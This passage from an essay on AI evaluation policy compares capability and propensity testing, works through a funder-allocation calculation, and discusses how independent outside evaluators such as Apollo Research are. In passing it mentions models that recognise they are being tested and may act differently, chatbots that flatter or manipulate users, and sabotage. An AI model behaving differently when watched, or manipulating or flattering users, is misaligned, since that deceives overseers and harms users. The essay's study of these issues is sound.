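where *θ* is the model's level of caution, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and *a* sets how sharply success falls outside that range. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) rises from 0 to 1, and *A* scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the range. If too much of a trait never hurts, the upper limit disappears and the formula becomes a standard model of capability.

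The researchers then trained software to predict whether each of 12 models would correctly answer questions from six existing tests, including the SAT and the LSAT. One version used ratings of how much each question required each of 18 abilities. A second version added ratings for three traits: risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge.

The trait ratings improved the software's predictions for 10 of the 12 models on a test it had not seen in training. The average gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the software would pick the correct one about two more times in every 100. For questions from tests it had trained on, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

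*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* supports the claim that propensities help predict performance on new tasks, but only slightly. The traits were mild, the outcome was a right or wrong answer, and the added ratings described the questions rather than the models' measured tendencies. The results don't show that a test can predict sabotage. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides more rubrics and questions, which should help other researchers check the method.

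OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compared how often models respected warnings in tests with how often they did so in real use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI was studying its own products, but the results suggest that propensity tests can help rank models even when the rates they measure are wrong.

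### Leaving societal effects to academics

One argument for testing capability first is that developers don't have to measure everything themselves, and each group should do the work that others can't. The argument applies even if societal effects matter as much as dangerous skills. Universities can study bias or jobs using released models and public data, and outsiders already publish far more detailed results on societal impact than developers do at launch. But few outsiders can test an unreleased model for hacking skill, and some weapons testing needs classified knowledge that only a government has.

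OpenAI gives a related reason for not relying on pre-release tests of harmful manipulation. It argues in its governance framework that influence operations are often "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". This argument has some merit, since a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it and whom it reaches, and a laboratory test can't reproduce either very well.

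Developers hold the data from monitoring how people use their chatbots. An academic can measure whether a chatbot persuades volunteers, but can't count how often it manipulates its users without seeing their conversations. Only OpenAI could have estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts in a given week. If developers leave the study of societal effects to academics but keep these records private, nobody will measure some of the most important effects.

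Developers could give approved researchers protected access to the records. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside evaluators access to unreleased models and internal data, but the initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards.

### Where outside money adds most

Some safety researchers accept that capability tests are useful, especially for forecasting when dangers will arrive, but think philanthropists and governments should spend their money elsewhere. Developers already pay for capability tests because the scores help them improve and sell their models. An outside grant may therefore fund work that would have happened anyway. Capability tests can also speed up AI development, since the tools that bring out a model's full ability also help developers build better products.

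A public propensity test, such as a ranking of how much each model flatters its users, could push developers to reduce flattery, because no developer wants the worst score. But developers are less likely to fund such a ranking themselves, particularly if flattery keeps customers coming back.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that developers supply 8 units of capability testing and 1 unit of propensity testing, and an outside funder has 10 units to add. The value of each kind of testing grows with the square root of its total, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. If the funder gives *c* units to capability and 10 − *c* to propensity, the total value is

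*w*·√(8 + *c*) + √(11 − *c*)

where *w* is the importance of capability testing relative to propensity testing. The best split is the one where an extra unit would be worth the same in either place.

With equal weights, both totals should be 9.5, so the funder gives 1.5 units to capability and 8.5 to propensity. If capability counts double, its total should be four times as large, at 15.2 against 3.8, so the funder gives 7.2 units to capability and 2.8 to propensity. The funder should give everything to capability only if *w* is above about 4.2.

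The best reply is that the 8 units may include little testing of dangerous skills. A company can advertise a high coding score, but few customers will pay for evidence about virus design. A sales benchmark doesn't replace a thorough biology test, which needs specialists and careful elicitation. If only 2 of the 8 units test dangerous skills and the other 6 do nothing for safety, the funder's best choice changes considerably.

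| Developers' useful capability testing | Weight on capability | Funder's units for capability | Funder's units for propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Equal | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | Double | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | Equal | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | Double | 8.4 | 1.6 |

A funder can therefore think capability testing is more important and still give most of the money to propensity testing, or think the two are equally important and divide the money almost evenly. The right split depends on what testing developers already do, which outsiders often can't see.

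The calculation also assumes that developers won't change their own spending in response to a grant. If a grant for biology tests leads a company to spend less on its own tests, the grant has mostly saved the company money. Outside propensity tests may also be worth less than the formula suggests if the funder can't access the most advanced models.

### Do evaluations mainly serve developers?

More sceptical critics think outside funders should spend much less on evaluations of any kind. They argue that a test result has little value unless a law stops companies from releasing a dangerous model, and that the money and talent spent on testing would do more good in campaigns for such laws. They also say evaluations let a company proceed until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model is safe.

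The critics also doubt that evaluators are independent. Developers decide who gets early access and on what terms, and people often move between developers and testing organisations. An evaluator that fears losing access may keep quiet, and the public may take its silence as reassurance. If the critics are right, more propensity testing would not solve the problem, because developers would control that access as well.

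One reply to the critics is that some laws do exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies' policies, notes that new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in reporting requirements. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet requirements in California and the EU. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the company's own Preparedness Framework, so the law has widened the range of risks covered, at least in OpenAI's written policies. But the company still sets the tiers and decides what risk to accept, so the critics are right that most results don't automatically stop a release.

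Defenders of evaluation also argue that lawmakers need working tests before they can write good rules. A ban on models that can help build weapons is hard to enforce if nobody knows how to measure that ability. Testing and campaigning may therefore support each other, although a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between them.

Companies have sometimes accepted part of the burden of proof by taking precautions when they couldn't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. But these precautions were voluntary, and a company can rewrite its policy.

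Two events in 2026 partly answered the complaint that tests never stop a model. After Amazon's findings, the US government imposed export controls that made Anthropic take Fable 5 offline. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But Amazon is a large company with direct access to the White House, and OpenAI made its decision itself, so neither case shows that a specialist outside evaluator can stop a release against a developer's wishes.

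The agreements that OpenAI signed in November may give such evaluators more influence. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

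These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result, and the company accepted them voluntarily. thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators still depend for access on a company they may have to criticise.
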